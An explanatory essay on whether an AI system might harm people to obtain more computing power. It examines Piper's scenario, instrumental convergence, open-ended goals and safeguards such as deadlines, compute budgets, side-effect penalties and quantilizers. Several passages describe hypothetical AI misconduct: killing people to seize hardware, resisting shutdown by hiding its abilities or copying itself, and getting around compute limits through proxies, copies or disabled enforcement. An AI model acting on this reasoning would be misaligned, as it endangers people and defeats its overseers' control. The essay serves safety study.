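# Could an AI system harm people in order to get more computing power?

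## The scenario and the premises it depends on

Computing power, or compute, means computer chips together with the time and electricity to run them. Every AI system runs on compute, and more of it improves results on many tasks. People own the world's chips, use them for their own purposes and can switch off whatever is running on them. Since at least 2001, writers on AI safety have asked what a very capable system might do to people who kept it from getting more hardware. This question is part of a broader concern that a machine could pursue a goal by means its makers never intended and would not have accepted.

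### Piper's scenario

The journalist Kelsey Piper described the scenario in *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity* (2018), a guide for general readers on the news site Vox. Developers give a sophisticated AI system the goal of estimating some number with high confidence. The system works out that it could be more confident if it used all the world's computing hardware, and that releasing a biological weapon to wipe out humanity would give it free use of that hardware. It releases the weapon, then calculates the number with higher confidence.

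In the story, the system reasons soundly about the hardware and delivers what its developers literally asked for. Nothing malfunctions, and the system has no grudge against anyone. Piper does not say what the number is or who wants it. She introduces the story as one that "keeps experts up at night", but she names no expert who tells it and gives no probability for it. She uses it as an illustration, alongside Stephen Hawking's comparison of humanity to an anthill in a valley that engineers are about to flood for a hydroelectric project.

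Vox published the guide on 21 December 2018 and updated it on 15 October 2020, the date given in the notes to Vox's podcast episode *An A.I. wrote this title*. A month later, the EA Handbook (2020), a reading course on the Effective Altruism Forum, included the guide in its readings on risks from AI. Piper's second guide for Vox, *AI experts are increasingly afraid of what they're creating* (28 November 2022), argues for the same danger without the story about hardware. Piper still warns that a powerful system might unleash a plague if that were the best way to do its job, and supports this with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that an optimiser often sets variables left out of its objective to extreme values.

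The 2018 scenario starts with a goal that people chose for a machine. In the 2022 guide, Piper focuses more on systems that learn from data and on how little their engineers understand about what happens inside them. The 2018 guide also mentions goals that a system picks up in training, but the number-estimating scenario doesn't involve them.

### Older versions

The idea of a machine that uses up the world's resources to do calculations is older than Piper's guide. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the 2003 edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, credit it to Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory. Minsky suggested that a program built to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might take over all the Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. In an AI Alignment Forum glossary entry, *Riemann Hypothesis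 Catastrophe*, the program converts all the matter in the solar system into computing material and exterminates humanity in the process. The entry attributes the idea only "possibly" to Minsky and refers to a discussion of it in Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), an early book-length work on how to build a benevolent AI.

A better-known related scenario is the paperclip maximiser, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Its only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible, and it eventually turns first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom did not offer this as a forecast. The LessWrong entry *Paperclip maximizer* explains that the example uses paperclips because nobody is likely to build such a machine and paperclips provoke little emotion. This keeps the focus on the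 point that a very capable system could have a goal unrelated to anything people care about.

Estimating a number is a more realistic example of a goal than making paperclips, because people already give computers such goals. Weather services, banks and polling firms ask for estimates every day, and greater confidence in an estimate seems to have no downside. More computing power also serves this goal directly, since the system can use it to make the estimate more certain. A paperclip maximiser needs steel and factories, and chips help it only by helping it plan. In this respect Piper's story is closer to Minsky's, in which a program tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis, than to Bostrom's paperclip story. But Minsky's program finishes its task once it has a valid proof, while an estimate can often become a little more certain for as long as the machine keeps running.

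The reason for the killing differs too. In the solar-system version of the Riemann story, people die because the machine wants the matter in and around them. In Piper's version, they die because they are using computers that the system wants. Her version is less far-fetched as engineering, but its reason for the killing depends entirely on the claim that people and the system would compete for hardware.

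### Agents, goals and maximisers

The argument about compute applies to agents in a narrow sense, meaning systems that choose actions for their expected effects. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* uses a broader definition, systems that perceive and act in some environment, which would include a thermostat. An agent in the narrow sense doesn't need feelings. Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity*, a blog post on AI risk, says an AI system might aim at some state of the world the way a chess program aims at checkmate, by making the calculations and plans that lead there.

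An agent's final goal is what it pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues because it helps achieve something else. For someone saving for a holiday, the holiday is the final goal and the money is an instrumental one. In Piper's scenario, the AI's final goal is a confident estimate, and getting the hardware and killing people are instrumental goals.

An open-ended objective is one that an agent can always satisfy a little better. For example, a person who wants their garden to look as good as possible can always find another weed to pull, whereas a person who wants to boil an egg is done when the egg is boiled.

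Expected utility is a way of scoring actions when their results are uncertain. For each action, one takes the value of every possible outcome, multiplies it by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the products:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

where a is the action, o runs over the outcomes, P is probability and U is value. Suppose that carrying an umbrella is a small nuisance, so that a day with it is worth 8 out of 10 in any weather, while a day without it is worth 10 if it stays dry and 2 if it rains. With a 40% chance of rain, leaving the umbrella at home scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8, and it is better to carry it. At a 10% chance the same sum gives 9.2, and it is better to leave it.

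A maximiser is an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected score on its goal. A shopper who was a maximiser and cared only about getting the lowest price on a television would drive to every shop in the country to save a penny, because the petrol and the lost week would not count. Most people who want a cheap television also care about their petrol and time, so they stop at a price that seems fair. Much of the disagreement over Piper's scenario is about whether a capable AI system would behave like the maximiser or the ordinary shopper.

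### The five premises

Published odds of an AI catastrophe do little to help judge the scenario. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports estimates of 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy and 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field. Hinton told CNN that anyone giving such numbers is "really just making a wild guess". A single figure also does not show which step of an argument the person giving it doubts. Piper's scenario depends on five premises.

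1. More compute always serves the goal better.
2. The system takes whatever action serves the goal best, whether that action lies inside or outside its task.
3. People compete with the system for the hardware, or would interfere with it, meaning that they would stop, change or limit it.
4. Nothing else that the system values outweighs the gain.
5. The system is able to take the hardware and to overcome the people who stand in its way.

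For a maximiser these come together in one comparison. Let u₀ be the value of the estimate that the system can make on the hardware people have given it, and u₁ the value of the estimate it could make on all the world's hardware. Let f be the value of what remains if an attempt to take the hardware fails, which may be nothing if people then switch the system off. Let p be the chance of success, and let c be the expected loss, in the same units, of everything else the system values. The system makes the attempt if

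p × u₁ + (1 − p) × f − c > u₀

Premise 1 makes u₁ larger than u₀. Premise 4 keeps c too small to cancel the gain, and premise 5 brings p close to one. The inequality determines what the system does only if premise 2 holds, meaning that the system considers actions outside its task and chooses by expected score. Premise 3 explains why the attempt involves violence. If the system could have all the hardware with everyone alive, and nobody would ever interfere, it would gain nothing by killing people.

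Piper nearly states the first premise and half of the third. Her system finds that all the world's hardware would give it more confidence. She leaves out the word "always", however, and a small change of wording hides the omission. The system's goal is an estimate with high confidence, but the result is one with higher confidence. A system told to be 99% sure could stop once it was, perhaps on a single machine. For a system to go from using one computer to seeking every computer, its objective has to be open-ended, "as confident as possible" rather than "confident enough", and more hardware has to keep helping however much is already running.

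The second premise does not appear in the three sentences, where the system simply does what scores best. Piper argues for it in the surrounding text, using a list of cases compiled by Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, in which AI systems did what people had told them to do and not what people wanted. In one, researchers tried to teach simulated creatures to jump and measured how far their feet rose off the ground; the creatures grew into tall poles and did flips. In another, a program playing the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* collected extra points by exploiting a bug that made a key reappear. These cases show that systems can score well in ways nobody intended. But each system stayed within its simulation or game, while Piper's scenario needs a system that goes outside its task, to machines nobody assigned to it and a weapon nobody mentioned. She supports that step with theory,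 mainly the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's example of a chess program that would take more computing power if it saw a way to get it.

On the third premise, the scenario mentions only competition for hardware, which would be free if people were gone. A few paragraphs later, Piper brings up interference, writing that Omohundro's chess program would also disrupt an attempt to turn off its computer mid-game if it could. Two questions later in the guide, she asks why nobody could just shut the computer off, and answers that a smart system would predict the attempt. It might avoid making anyone nervous, pretend to be less able than it is, or send copies of itself elsewhere over the internet. Competition gives a system a reason to act against people for as long as they use chips it could be using, while the risk of interference gives it a reason even if they use none.

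The scenario also depends heavily on a fourth, unstated premise, that human life has no weight in the system's decisions. Piper gives her system only one goal, so c is zero by construction. Hawking's anthill comparison makes this seem natural, since most people would flood an anthill to build a dam. But the same engineer would not drown a town to get slightly more electricity, because the engineer cares about other things besides electricity. The comparison assumes that people would matter as little to the system as ants do to an engineer. Whether that would be true of a system trained on many tasks, with human approval as part of the training, is a separate question.

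Piper relies on the word "sophisticated" for the fifth premise. The system must obtain a pathogen that kills everyone, release it before anyone can respond, and keep control of the computers afterwards. Elsewhere in the guide she argues that such ability is possible in principle, because computing keeps getting cheaper and a machine that was good at engineering AI systems could build better ones. She also says that the systems of 2018 were nowhere near it. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems still could not cause humanity to lose control. That finding applies to the systems available for assessment, and AI has been changing quickly. It also concerns what systems can do, while a maximiser's choice depends on its own estimate of p. A system that overrated its chances might make the attempt, and could harm people even if it failed.

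## How much extra computing power is worth to a system with a numerical goal

Piper's scenario assumes that more computing power always serves the goal better. For numerical work this is nearly always true in the weak sense that a larger computer seldom makes an estimate worse. But how much the estimate improves depends on how the system calculates it, and a system deciding whether to seize hardware would have to weigh that improvement against the chance of failing.

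### What sixteen times the hardware does for an estimate

Random sampling is one of the most common ways to estimate a number. Pollsters apply it to voters, and insurers apply it to simulated storms. Suppose an insurer wants to know the average yearly hurricane damage on some coast. Its computer simulates many possible years and takes the average. A single simulated year misses the true average by some typical amount, σ. The misses are independent of one another, so they partly cancel out. The variance (the typical miss squared) of a sum of n years is n × σ², and dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n². That leaves σ²/n, and the typical error of the average is its square root:

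error = σ / √n

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many samples, and one more correct decimal digit takes a hundred times as many. If an estimate from one simulated year is typically off by $10 billion, 10,000 simulated years reduce the error to $100 million, and a million reduce it to $10 million.

How much computing power a system could take depends partly on how much hardware exists. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, and serves as a common unit for adding up different kinds of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) bases the unit on a chip's peak rate of simple 8-bit operations, which is 1,979 trillion per second for an H100. Manufacturers had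 sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the estimate of 16 million assumes that chips start operating three months after they are sold. With a six-month lag, it would be about 12 million. The estimate covers only AI chips, not the world's phones, laptops and ordinary servers.

Suppose a system starts with 1 million H100-equivalents and seizes all 16 million. That starting point is realistic for a large AI developer, since Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Anthropic had at least 1 million and OpenAI had about 1.7 million. The system can draw 16 times as many samples in the same time, so its error becomes √16 = 4 times smaller. This adds log₁₀ 4, or about 0.6, decimal digits of accuracy. The insurer's error of $100 million would fall to $25 million.

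So taking over every AI chip on Earth wouldn't give this system one more correct digit. The uncertainty in Epoch's figures makes little difference to this result. The gain is 0.54 of a digit with a world total of 12 million and 0.65 with 20 million. The amount of hardware the system starts with matters far more. A system running on a single H100 would multiply its hardware by 16 million and gain 3.6 digits. Piper does not say how much hardware her system already has, but a system on one chip would seem the least able to take over the rest.

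A system can get the same 0.6 of a digit more slowly by running on its own chips for 16 days instead of one. Its owner can also buy more chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, and at that rate a fleet becomes 16 times larger in two years.

Sampling error is also only part of the total error. If the insurer's model of storms is wrong, more samples won't fix the mistake, because every simulated year contains it. Suppose the sampling error and the model error are each $100 million. If they are independent, the total error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about $141 million. Sixteen times the hardware cuts the sampling error to $25 million, but this reduces the total by only roughly a quarter, to about $103 million. More hardware would keep reducing the total, but by less and less, and never below the $100 million model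 error. To do much better, the insurer would need measurements of real storms.

### Three goals and the odds they require

A small gain is no protection against a maximiser, which would act for any gain at all if the attempt cost nothing. What matters is how the gain compares with what the system could lose. With s for the chance that the seizure succeeds, and every other cost left aside, a maximiser gives up its present score u₀ for a gamble between u₁ (all the hardware) and f (a failed attempt) if

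s > (u₀ − f) / (u₁ − f)

The right-hand side is the break-even chance of success. It differs greatly between three goals that all sound like requests for a good number.

Suppose first that the system's score is the probability that its final answer is right. That probability is now 0.99, and if the system tries to seize more hardware and fails, people will switch it off and throw the answer away. Then u₀ is 0.99 and f is 0. Because a probability can't exceed 1, more hardware can add at most 0.01 to the score, while a failed attempt would lose the full 0.99. The attempt therefore raises the expected score only if s exceeds 0.99. The system has this much reason to hold back only because its answer is already good. If the probability of a right answer were 0.5, the attempt could raise the expected score with s just above 0.5, so a system that was doing badly at its job would have much less reason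 to hold back.

Now suppose the system has already delivered its answer and the answer will stand whatever the system does next, though it can still submit a better one. A failed seizure leaves the score at 0.99, so f equals u₀ and the break-even chance is zero. Any attempt that might improve the answer is then worth making, unless the system assigns a penalty to the attempt itself. Even a small penalty would outweigh the gain. With a 1% chance of success, the attempt adds at most 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the expected score, so a system that assigned it a penalty of more than 0.0001 would not try to seize the hardware.

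Finally, suppose a machine calculates digits of pi for as long as it runs, and its score is the number of digits computed. Output is roughly proportional to compute, so 16 times the hardware gives about 16 times the digits. If a failed attempt to get that hardware loses everything, the attempt breaks even when its chance of success is 1/16, or about 6%.

| What the system's score counts | Score now | Score with all the hardware | Score after a failed attempt | The attempt pays if |
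|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a right answer | 0.99 | at most 1 | 0 | s is above 0.99 |
| Probability of a right answer, already delivered | 0.99 | at most 1 | 0.99 | s is above 0 and the answer improves |
| Number of digits computed | 1 unit | 16 units | 0 | s is above 1/16 |

More hardware would help all three systems in the table pursue their goals, but that fact alone is almost no help in predicting which of them would try to take it. That depends on how steeply a system's score rises with extra compute, whether the score has a maximum, and what the system loses if the attempt fails.

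The sampling example shows that extra compute can be useful to a system without being worth the risk of trying to get it. Suppose an answer counts as right if it falls within a certain margin of the truth, and the system's estimates do so 99 times in 100. If the errors follow a bell curve and the model is sound, using extra hardware to make the errors four times smaller reduces the chance of missing the margin to less than one in a trillion trillion. Even so, trying to get the hardware is worthwhile only if the attempt is more than 99% likely to work.

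The break-even chance for digits can fall well below 1/16 if the seizure also gives the system more time. Suppose people plan to end the computation after a month, but a successful seizure would let it run for ten years. The system would then have 120 times as long on 16 times the hardware, and could compute 1,920 times as many digits. The break-even chance would be about 0.05%. Most of the gain comes from the extra time, so preventing people from stopping the computation can be a much stronger reason for such a system to act than taking the chips they are using.

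The goal makes a difference for a system that might fail, but *Prediction*, a forum post about what an uncontrollable AI would do with the Earth, argues that the goal hardly matters. According to the post, an AI with any goal that has no time limit would first turn the Earth into a giant computer to raise its own intelligence and make a better plan. It might put off its actual task for millions of years. The post is about an AI that can already overcome human resistance, which means that s is close to 1. The attempt is then worthwhile in every row of the table as long as the score can still rise, so the post and the calculation agree about such a system.

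One commenter on the post doubts that extra intelligence keeps its value. A chess program can't beat a human master who starts with a large enough advantage, such as an extra rook, however clever the program is. The post's author replies that some tasks have no such limit, such as calculating digits of pi and predicting the future. Pi is a better example than prediction, because a forecast also depends on measurements and its chance of being right has an upper limit.

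### Targets and endless checking

If the danger comes from goals that are never finished, an obvious answer is to give the system a goal it can finish, such as "reach 99% confidence, then stop". Ordinary statistical software works this way. It draws samples until the error is small enough and then stops, because it never compares stopping with continuing.

A system that maximises expected utility may find a reason to keep acquiring resources even after it has reached its numerical goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check that there are 32 and that they all meet the specification. It could then run more tests to check the first ones. Each test adds less expected utility than the one before, but the agent keeps testing, and keeps acquiring resources for more tests,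 as long as testing adds something and no other action has a higher expected utility.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom extends the argument to a target with a range. An AI told to make between 800,000 and 1.5 million paperclips can never be certain that it has done so, because its only evidence is its perceptions and memories, which could be mistaken. It might therefore build a huge computer to look for some obscure way in which it had failed. John Danaher discusses this argument in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Bostrom calls this kind of disaster infrastructure profusion, in which a system with a modest goal turns a large part of its surroundings into equipment for serving that goal. His examples include the machine that converts the solar system into a computer to settle the Riemann hypothesis.

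Bostrom's argument that the agent would never stop checking depends on a condition he states himself, that the agent loses nothing relevant by continuing. Suppose the agent starts with a 1% doubt that it has met its target, and each check removes half of the remaining doubt. The first check adds 0.5 percentage points to its probability of success, the second adds 0.25, and so on. If the agent loses nothing by checking, it always has a reason to check again. If it loses even a millionth of the value of success with each check, it stops after 13 checks, because it would lose more than it gained from the fourteenth.

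However, a drawback of using more computing power deters a system only if it lowers the system's own score. An electricity bill that its owner pays would not stop a system whose only goal is to have made 32 paperclips. The system would stop if recounting the paperclips took time from other goals, or if seizing hardware might provoke people into undoing its work. Bostrom accepts that acquiring more resources may often not be worthwhile for agents that have no easy way to do so, or that have rivals as powerful as they are. Endless checking is therefore a strong objection to giving a very powerful maximiser one narrow target and no other goals. The objection applies much less to a system for which more checking would have even a slight drawback.

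A target for confidence differs from a target for paperclips because it is met at a set probability, so a system that aims for 99% confidence gains nothing by reaching 99.9%. It might still doubt that it calculated the 99% correctly, but it need not keep checking until no doubt remains. The economist Herbert Simon called this way of choosing "satisficing", which means looking for an option that is good enough and then stopping.

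The weakness of satisficing is that it doesn't determine which good-enough option the system will choose. Running the sampling program on one machine for a week may give 99% confidence, and so may taking over every data centre on Earth. If both meet the target, a pure satisficer has no preference between them. IEET reports Bostrom's objection that nothing guarantees a system would reach a 95% threshold in a way people would find natural. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group, describes a related difficulty. A satisficer might build a maximiser to do the job, since maximising is a very effective way to get a good-enough result.

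These objections show that satisficing doesn't rule out extreme actions, but they don't show that a satisficer would be likely to take them. A system that considers simple plans before elaborate ones would find the plan to use one machine for a week long before it reached a plan for world conquest, and it would stop searching there. After going through Bostrom's replies, Danaher writes "I don't know what to make of all this", because each reply relies on a far-fetched possibility and he sees no settled way to judge how probable such possibilities become once a system is extremely capable.

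### Deadlines

Another way to limit a goal is to shorten its time horizon. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, suggests that short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil would make long-term investment in infrastructure less valuable than working directly on the task.

Suppose the machine that computes digits has 30 days, and that seizing the world's hardware would take the first 20 and produce no digits. It would then have 10 days at 16 times the speed, which gives the output of 160 ordinary days instead of 30. The break-even chance of success rises from 1/16 to 30/160, or about 19%. If the seizure took 29 days, the remaining day would give the output of only 16 ordinary days, so the machine would compute fewer digits than if it had not tried, even if the seizure were certain to succeed.

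A fixed deadline also puts an end to checking, as long as the score depends only on what the system has delivered by then. If the estimate is due at noon on Friday, computing on Saturday can't affect the score. The instruction "as soon as possible" makes the system hurry, but sets no time after which further work is useless.

Deadlines have their own weaknesses. Some of the most valuable work people would want from an AI system, such as developing a drug or running a business, takes years, so the deadline would leave plenty of time to acquire hardware. Short deadlines in a long series may not help either. If a system has to deliver an estimate every month and its monthly scores are added together, hardware that it takes in January will improve every later estimate. Deadlines also make hardware more valuable in one respect, because they limit how long the system can run. A system with 16 days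 to spare can match the world's chips by running for longer, but one whose answer is due tomorrow needs more chips to get more samples.

Discounting is a softer kind of deadline, in which a result counts for less the later it comes. Commenters on *Prediction* raised it as an objection to the idea that a machine would spend millions of years preparing for its task. The author concedes that the argument may then fail in some cases, but replies that a large enough gain would still justify waiting. At a discount rate of 10% a year, for example, 16 times the output is worth a delay of up to 29 years. Bostrom makes a related point about expansion into space. Discounting reduces the present value of resources acquired in the distant future, but it reduces the present cost of acquiring them by the same factor, so the agent has no reason to stop at any particular time. Discounting can keep a system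 from putting off its task forever, but the system can still have reason to seek more hardware.

### Compute budgets

As a safeguard, a commenter on *Superintelligence 12* proposes limiting how many processor cycles an AI may spend on planning, how much energy it may use and the area in which it may act. The commenter adds that Bostrom considers similar suggestions at length and still thinks such a system would be extremely difficult to constrain.

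A computing budget can be written into the goal or enforced from outside. If the score counts only work done within, say, 1,000 chip-hours, then u₁ is no larger than u₀ and the system gains nothing by taking more chips. Outside enforcement relies on access controls and software that cuts off any job that exceeds its allowance. This leaves the goal unchanged, so more hardware would still improve the score, and the system stays within the budget only as long as it can't get around the controls.

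*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) describes several ways around such restrictions. An agent could act through people or organisations, copy itself, build tools or successors that the restriction does not cover, or disable the mechanism that enforces it. It could also do something its designers had not foreseen. The paper presents these as steps in an argument about agents with unlimited powers of optimisation, and takes no position on whether such agents are realistic or whether the argument's conclusion is true. An outside limit may still hold against a system of limited ability.

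A compute budget written into the goal has to specify whose compute counts. Suppose a system has used up its 1,000 chip-hours and then emails a university, which agrees to run a large simulation on its own machines and send back the result. If the budget covers only the system's own chips, the system has gained extra compute while staying within its limit. It could do the same with a copy of itself running under another name. If the budget covers all computing that results from the system's actions, the total becomes very hard to measure, since an ordinary report may lead its readers to run computations of their own. A compute budget also doesn't limit other resources. A forecaster that can't get more chips may still improve its estimate by obtaining private data.

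### Penalties for side effects

Instead of limiting a particular resource, designers could subtract points for everything the system changes apart from doing its task. Its score becomes

U − λ × D

where U is its success at the task, D is a measure of how far the world departs from what it would otherwise have been, and λ (lambda) is the weight of the penalty. A seizure of the world's data centres would change a great deal, so it should have a very large D.

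Suppose the machine that computes digits has a 50% chance of seizing all the hardware if it tries. Staying on its own chips is worth 1 unit, and the attempt is worth 0.5 × 16 = 8 units. If the ordinary run has a D of 1 and the attempt has a D of 1,000, the system does the ordinary run for any λ between about 0.007 and 1, which gives designers a wide range to choose from. With a smaller λ, the system attempts the seizure, and with a larger one, even the ordinary run is not worth doing.

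Now suppose that D is a poor measure that counts only damage to buildings and equipment. If the system can take over the data centres with software alone, the attempt might have a D of only 2. Then no weight works, because the system chooses the seizure when λ is below 4 and does nothing when λ is above 4. The penalty is useful only if the measure separates harmful plans from ordinary ones, which requires designers to define in advance what counts as harm.

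One participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 12* thinks it is easy to write a safe instruction, such as to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people or preventing the world from going on as usual. The participant argues that any disastrous way of carrying this out would violate the second half of the instruction, and that a system that can understand "paperclip" should be able to understand "as usual". This is persuasive as a point about language, since a system that understands one half of the sentence would probably understand the other. The difficulty is in turning the sentence into a goal the system actually pursues. Kovarik and colleagues give a reason to expect imperfect results, because concepts such as "being alive" rest on abstractions and assumptions that are hard to capture formally.

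"As usual" also needs a standard of comparison. If D measures change from the world as it is today, the system scores better when nothing changes, so it has a reason to stop other people from changing things. If D measures the difference from a world in which the system had done nothing, the good effects of its work also count as side effects, unless someone has listed them as part of the task. An AI that helped to cure a disease could then improve its score by keeping the number of deaths the same as it would have been without the cure.

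All of these limits assume that the system is certain of its goal. Researchers have proposed uncertainty about what people want as a separate safeguard, because it might give a system a reason to accept being switched off.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a more mathematical form of satisficing, which she called a quantilizer, in a paper for a 2016 workshop. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, such as the probability that a human would take it. The system ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top ones that together make up a fraction q of the total probability, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

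With q = 0.01, this is like ranking 10,000 plans that ordinary experts might come up with and picking one at random from the best 100. A maximiser would take the top plan, and a strange plan is likely to rank there if the scoring has left something out.

Taylor proved a limit on the harm that a quantilizer can be expected to do, and the reasoning is short. Let γ(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution, and let c(a) be the harm it does, which is never less than zero. The expected harm of an ordinary action is the sum of γ(a) × c(a) over all actions. A quantilizer draws only from the top group. The probabilities in that group add up to q, so each has to be divided by q to make them add up to one. Its expected harm is therefore

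(1/q) × Σ γ(a) × c(a), summed over the top group only

The sum over the top group can't be larger than the sum over all actions, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times the ordinary level, or 100 times for q = 0.01. The limit holds for every kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of, which is a big advantage over a penalty for side effects. MIRI adds that no other method with the same guarantee would get a higher expected score than quantilizing.

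Suppose one in a million plans in the base distribution involves seizing other people's computers. Even if all of these plans scored well enough to be in the top group, the quantilizer would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing one. A maximiser with the same list would certainly choose one if it had the highest score.

A factor of 100 is reassuring only when the ordinary level of harm is very low. If one ordinary plan in a million would kill everyone, multiplying that risk by 100 gives up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction, which is far too high a risk to take for a better estimate. The guarantee also weakens with repetition. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where a system makes many choices in sequence. Each choice can make a particular step up to 100 times more likely, so a harmful sequence of three steps can become up to a million times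 more likely than under ordinary choices. A system that ran a 1 in 10,000 risk of disaster on each of 10,000 occasions would have about a 63% chance of causing one.

The choice of base distribution matters just as much. *When to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why human demonstrations might be a good source. People who write down a goal may leave out some kinds of failure, but they should at least include the mistakes they often make themselves. The post treats this as a condition for the method to work. The demonstrations also need to vary. If a model predicts almost exactly what an expert would do, the top 1% of its predictions is the same action as the rest, and the system does no better than the expert.

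Using a quantilizer is a good way to address the worry that a satisficer would build a maximiser. Handing a decision to a maximiser may be an excellent way to get a good-enough result, but if people hardly ever do it, the base distribution gives it a very low probability, and the quantilizer will seldom choose it. The drawback is that the system also misses brilliant plans that people hardly ever think of. This drawback is minor for estimating a number, since people have been doing that for a long time and their better methods are good.

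A quantilizer would still pursue compute, because getting more of it is ordinary behaviour among AI developers. Epoch AI reports that in 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent an entire data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second one. A quantilizer that learned from people in this business would often try to get more chips, usually by signing a contract.

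## The claim that most goals give a reason to gain resources

A developer that wants to sell a chatbot and one that wants to predict how proteins fold both need data centres. If AI systems with different goals also needed the same resources, Piper's scenario would not depend on the goal she chose. A system that designs bridges or plays chess would have as much reason to want the world's computers as one that estimates numbers. Writers on AI safety have argued for this since at least 2008. If they are right, Piper's story about one badly chosen instruction is a warning about capable AI systems in general.

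### Omohundro's chess robot

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm, and uses a chess-playing robot as an example. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes the robot in more detail. Its goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. It needs computing power to run its algorithms and could spend money on chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to seek both. Since its goal gives no weight to anything except chess, it has no reason to avoid breaking into computers or robbing banks to get them. The goal is open-ended because it sets no limit on the number of games to win. A program that only had to win its current game would have much less use for extra money.

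Omohundro calls the search for resources a drive, and defines drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The claim is therefore about what systems do by default, and Omohundro thinks people can change that. He recommends giving systems cooperative goals and building laws and enforcement around them, much as societies do with human sociopaths. The definition makes the claim hard to test, because a system that shows no interest in resources may never have had the tendency, or may have lost it in training. Only someone who knows what the training did can tell which.

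The argument assumes that the robot is a maximiser. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a transcript of his conference talk on the paper, gives a reason to expect this. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If it pays $200 for each move to a city it likes better, after three moves it is back where it started and $600 poorer. A system able to examine and rewrite itself would try to remove every such flaw. A theorem from economics shows that an agent without these flaws behaves as if it maximises expected utility.

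Bostrom accepts most of Omohundro's conclusions but doubts that agents have a strong general reason to remove every inconsistency in their preferences. An agent that doesn't expect to meet anyone clever enough to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them and saves the effort of fixing them. Many people have slightly inconsistent preferences and never lose money because of it. So the claim that a maximiser would want resources is easier to accept than the claim that any sufficiently clever system would become a maximiser.

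Existing chess programs are also very unlike Omohundro's robot. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, calls Piper's guide misguided and criticises Omohundro's paper. Ordinary chess software supports the criticism. It searches through board positions, and "winning" means reaching certain positions. Buying a faster processor is not among the moves it considers, so it can beat every human player without having a reason to rob a bank. Omohundro's robot needs a model of a world with banks in it, and a goal that actions in that world can serve. In the talk, however, Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that acts in the world to accomplish a goal, which excludes a program that only searches through chess positions. *The Basic AI Drives* reports no experiment with a system that acts in the world, and *AI prediction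 case study 5*, part of a series that assesses predictions about AI, classes the paper's claim as based on philosophical argument and expert judgement.

### Bostrom's thesis and the wish to dominate

Bostrom gave the idea its usual name and wording in 2012. According to his instrumental convergence thesis, certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists continued operation, unchanged goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Philosophers had used this form of argument before. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, compares it to John Rawls's "primary goods", the things people need whatever their idea of a good life, which Rawls used to argue for principles of justice.

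Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He points out that most people file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. They file because not filing would cause trouble that got in the way of other things they want.

The tax return also helps to answer a well-known objection. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (*Scientific American*, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that intelligence does not by itself produce a wish to dominate. They argued that humans have that wish because they descend from social primates, for whom rank mattered to survival. Machines, in their view, have no such ancestry, and engineers have no need to build the wish into them.

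Zador and LeCun are right that a machine need not share the human wish to dominate, and Bostrom says much the same. Even an alien would probably care about food, injury and offspring, because it too would have evolved, while an artificial mind might care about none of these. But Bostrom's thesis doesn't require such a wish. A system that ranks plans by how many chess games they win will rank a plan with more processors higher if that plan wins more games. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the same point in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, where they note that an action which increases a system's influence can score best even when the scoring gives influence no value of its own.

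Evolution also gave humans sympathy and loyalty, so a machine that lacks the human wish for rank because it didn't evolve would lack these too, unless its training supplied them. The objection is stronger when applied to goals in general. Evolution gave humans aims that last for years, and a system without lasting aims has little reason to gather resources for later. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that training a system with rewards doesn't show that it tries to maximise reward once it is in use. Researchers therefore have to study AI systems to find out whether they have the kind of goals that Bostrom's thesis assumes.

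### When extra options help

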